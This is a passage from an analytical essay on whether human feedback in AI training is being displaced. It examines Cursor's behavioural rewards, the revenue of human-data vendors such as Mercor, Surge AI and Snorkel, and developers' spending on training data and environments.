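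These automatic rewards may have produced much of the recent progress. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came from the later stages of training and from using more compute for reinforcement learning. If OpenAI's experience is typical, it strengthens Shah's argument that capabilities must come from nearly free data. But SemiAnalysis also reports that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs, and that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining.

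### Products that learn from their users

Cursor's model updates, made every five hours, show that a company can train a commercial product on what its users do. The company pays nothing for each reward because its customers already decide whether to keep the model's edits, but it needs a great many customers.

Suppose users keep 80% of the edits made by one version of a model and 81% of those made by another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with an ordinary statistical test, a developer needs about 25,000 edits from each version. Collecting both sets within five hours requires 10,000 edits an hour. A start-up whose users see 1,000 edits a day would need 50 days, and might well prefer to pay a few programmers for feedback instead. So behavioural signals are cheapest for companies that already have many users, and a new competitor can't simply choose to use them.

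User data can also help with other kinds of reward. Barber and Denain note that a company like Cursor can use it to build training tasks that a program grades. In the online shop example, a programmer who undoes the model's fix and writes a better one has supplied a realistic problem, a solution and perhaps a test. These could be more useful than the rejection itself.

Other companies pay for access to users. Micro1, which sells data to AI developers, gives a client company an unfinished AI agent and collects feedback on the agent's work, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Inc. Russia. This is closer to human feedback than pressing Tab is, because Micro1 asks people for their opinion of the output. The feedback also comes from people who know the work well because it is their job. If such schemes grow, more of the human judgement used in training could come from employees trying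 out a product, and less from contractors who rate answers all day.

### The market for human work

The companies that sell human work to AI developers are growing very fast, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story of displacement. Their figures vary in reliability. Innodata is listed on a stock exchange and publishes its results, which International Business Times' *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins* reports. Snorkel AI's chief executive gave its figures to Reuters for *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Mercor's figures come from a public statement by its chief executive, quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, and from a financial document obtained by The Information. 茄子 (2026) summarises The Information's report in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. Micro1's figure comes from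 an unnamed TechCrunch source, as reported by Inc. Russia. Surge AI is a private company, and its figure comes from Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*.

| Company | Latest sales figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | Financial document |
| Mercor | $2 billion a year, at June's rate | Chief executive |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion in 2025 | Press report |
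| Handshake | Over $1 billion a year, at the rate reached earlier in 2026 | Press report |
| Micro1 | $500 million a year, up from $100 million eight months before | Unnamed source |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million a year, up from about $20 million a year before | Chief executive |
| Innodata | $90.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 54% | Published results |

Scale AI is missing because its most informative recent figure is a valuation rather than sales. Reuters reports that Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025, which values the whole company at about $29 billion.

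Most of these numbers are annual rates, which companies usually get by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. Mercor's $2 billion implies sales of $167 million in June, but its average over the first half of the year was $102 million a month. Sales are growing, though customers haven't yet paid Mercor $2 billion in any year. Contractors receive about two-thirds of what Mercor bills, so at June's rate well over $1 billion a year goes to human experts, which is evidence against displacement.

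The research firm Gartner put spending on data for AI at under $1 billion in 2025 and nearly $6.5 billion in 2027, according to Inc. Russia. But Surge alone reportedly took in more than Gartner's 2025 total. Gartner may be counting something narrower, but until its definition is clear, its forecast is a poor guide to how much developers spend on people.

Investors expect the growth to continue. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that the November round valued the company at $20 billion, ten times its annualized revenue in June. Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a Chinese company that reached that valuation on only $30 million in orders. Both valuations are based on expected sales, so they aren't evidence that those sales will happen.

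### What the money buys

Sales of human work would be good evidence for human feedback if the work were mainly judging outputs. The figures above don't show whether it is, because none of them separates judging outputs from the other things these companies sell, such as rubrics and training environments. Some of the work does involve judging outputs. Mercor's contractors include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates, and 茄子 describes them as evaluating models' answers to make them more accurate and better reasoned.

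Snorkel shows how the work is changing. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that its experts devise scenarios, tasks and grading rubrics, while AI does much of the laborious checking. The company sells finished data rather than hours of labour. The experts do most of their work before the model produces its outputs, so little of it is human feedback in the strict sense.

Mercor is moving the same way. In July it bought Deeptune, a training-environment designer that Mercor's chief executive had backed (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback for certain tasks (茄子), so Mercor may be protecting itself in case its original product is displaced. Mercor's total sales doubled in the four months to June, but its sales of human feedback would still have fallen if their share of the total dropped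 by more than half.

Human-data companies also build tests of finished models. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tax work in 50 environments containing 1,789 files. In one case, a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to complete its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly concluded that she would qualify for a tax break on either date, but didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale is delayed. A general rater would probably have approved the answer. A tax specialist can notice the missing deadline and add it to a rubric, so that later graders don't have to spot it themselves.

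This is one reason demand has moved from general raters to specialists. Ratner told Reuters that developers want harder and higher-stakes data than simple labelling provides. The 2025 layoffs of general raters at xAI, the developer of Grok, were part of the same shift. Current models can probably do much of what general raters did, so developers are replacing human judgement least where it is most expensive. They seem to be cutting the judgements that a model can imitate, although under a simple version of the argument from competition they would cut the expensive ones first.

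The sellers expect this to continue, though they have an interest in saying so. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. Ratner predicts that all the data of value to AI developers will have "some human input in the foreseeable future", though "some" could mean very little. He adds that all of this data will also need automated methods.

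Automation is spreading inside these companies. PYMNTS reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, though it spends much more than either on contractors. Micro1 is producing more data without people, such as automatic descriptions of videos, and can sell some of its data to several customers at a gross margin of 80% to 90%, according to Inc. Russia. Micro1 also plans to spend $1 billion in a year on companies' internal messages and documents. An AI developer could keep buying from the same "human data" company for years while getting less and less human judgement for its money.

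Mercor's forecasts point in that direction. According to 茄子, the company told investors that it expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. The cost of delivering its products includes contractors' pay, so at a 56% margin that pay would be at most 44% of sales, down from about two-thirds today. Contractors' total pay could still rise if sales grew fast enough.

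Vendors' sales can also fall without any loss of human feedback. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build large AI models. A founder told Barber and Denain that these companies were doing substantially more of their data work in-house. A rater who moves from Mercor to OpenAI's payroll is no longer counted in the market figures but still judges outputs. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach, a reason unrelated to the value of human judgement.

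### How much AI developers spend

Figures from the buyers would avoid some of these problems, but few are available. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI forecast spending $500 million to acquire training data in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), which cites the Financial Times and its unnamed sources, says OpenAI spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025. The 2026 data forecast is about 2.6% of that 2025 spending.

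If the $500 million covers human feedback, it presumably covers licensed text and other data too, so human feedback would cost less than 2.6%, far below Christiano's 10% gap. But the forecast may leave out human work that OpenAI counts under another heading, so this is only a rough guide.

Estimates for training environments differ even more. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year, but Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that it was spending tens of millions a year with suppliers of programming and computer-use environments, and expected spending to grow three to five times into 2026. If the starting point was $50 million, that gives $150 million to $250 million. A venture capital firm has more reason to exaggerate a young market than to play it down, so its lower figure deserves some weight. Both figures could also be accurate, because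 Anthropic may not have spent the budget it discussed, or may buy other kinds of environment or build its own.

These sums count against the third premise of the argument from competition, that developers compete too closely to keep paying for quality their customers hardly notice. OpenAI's net loss rose eightfold in 2025, on costs of more than $34 billion. A company that investors will fund through losses of that size is under little pressure to save 2% by getting rid of its raters, and much more to release a better model than its rivals. It will pay people for as long as it thinks they help with that. The premise could become true if investors lose patience and developers have to compete on price.

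### How far the inference goes

Commercial adoption shows that companies can afford human feedback, contrary to the old claim that it is too expensive to use at all. But they might still replace it if a cheaper signal of similar quality became available. OpenAI didn't have that option when it chose human rankings for InstructGPT, because there was no good AI judge at the time.

What companies have done since gives a mixed answer, and the four measures of displacement help to explain why.

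| Measure | What has happened to human feedback | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | People almost certainly supply a very small share | Good |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | Its share has probably fallen a long way since 2022 | Fair, from a few developers |
| Spending | Payments to people have risen steeply; the part that buys judgements of outputs is unknown | Good for the first, poor for the second |
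| Influence | Unknown | Almost none |

The result for labels follows from how training environments work. Erdil and colleagues assume that a developer runs 320 attempts at each task and that a program or an AI judge scores every one. Even if an expert also judged one output per task, people would make only one of every 321 judgements.

R1 is the best-documented recent case of how a developer uses compute for reinforcement learning, and hardly any of that compute went to training with a reward derived from human feedback. Other developers may divide their compute differently. OpenAI and Anthropic buy a great deal of human work but don't publish enough detail to tell.

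Human feedback appears to be holding up best when measured by spending, but spending is also the easiest measure to misread. Payments to experts who write tasks and rubrics support the view that human judgement is moving to an earlier stage of training, but not that people still judge what models produce. An outsider would need to know how many of the hours that Mercor and Surge sell are spent reading models' answers, and how many are spent preparing tasks and the criteria by which a machine will grade the answers.

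Commercial behaviour provides the least evidence about how much human feedback influences models, which is the main concern about displacement. Developers might keep buying expert judgements because those judgements change their models in ways users value, but they might also buy them out of caution or because they cost little compared with computing. None of the five developers in the earlier table has published a comparison of a current model with the same model retrained without its human feedback.
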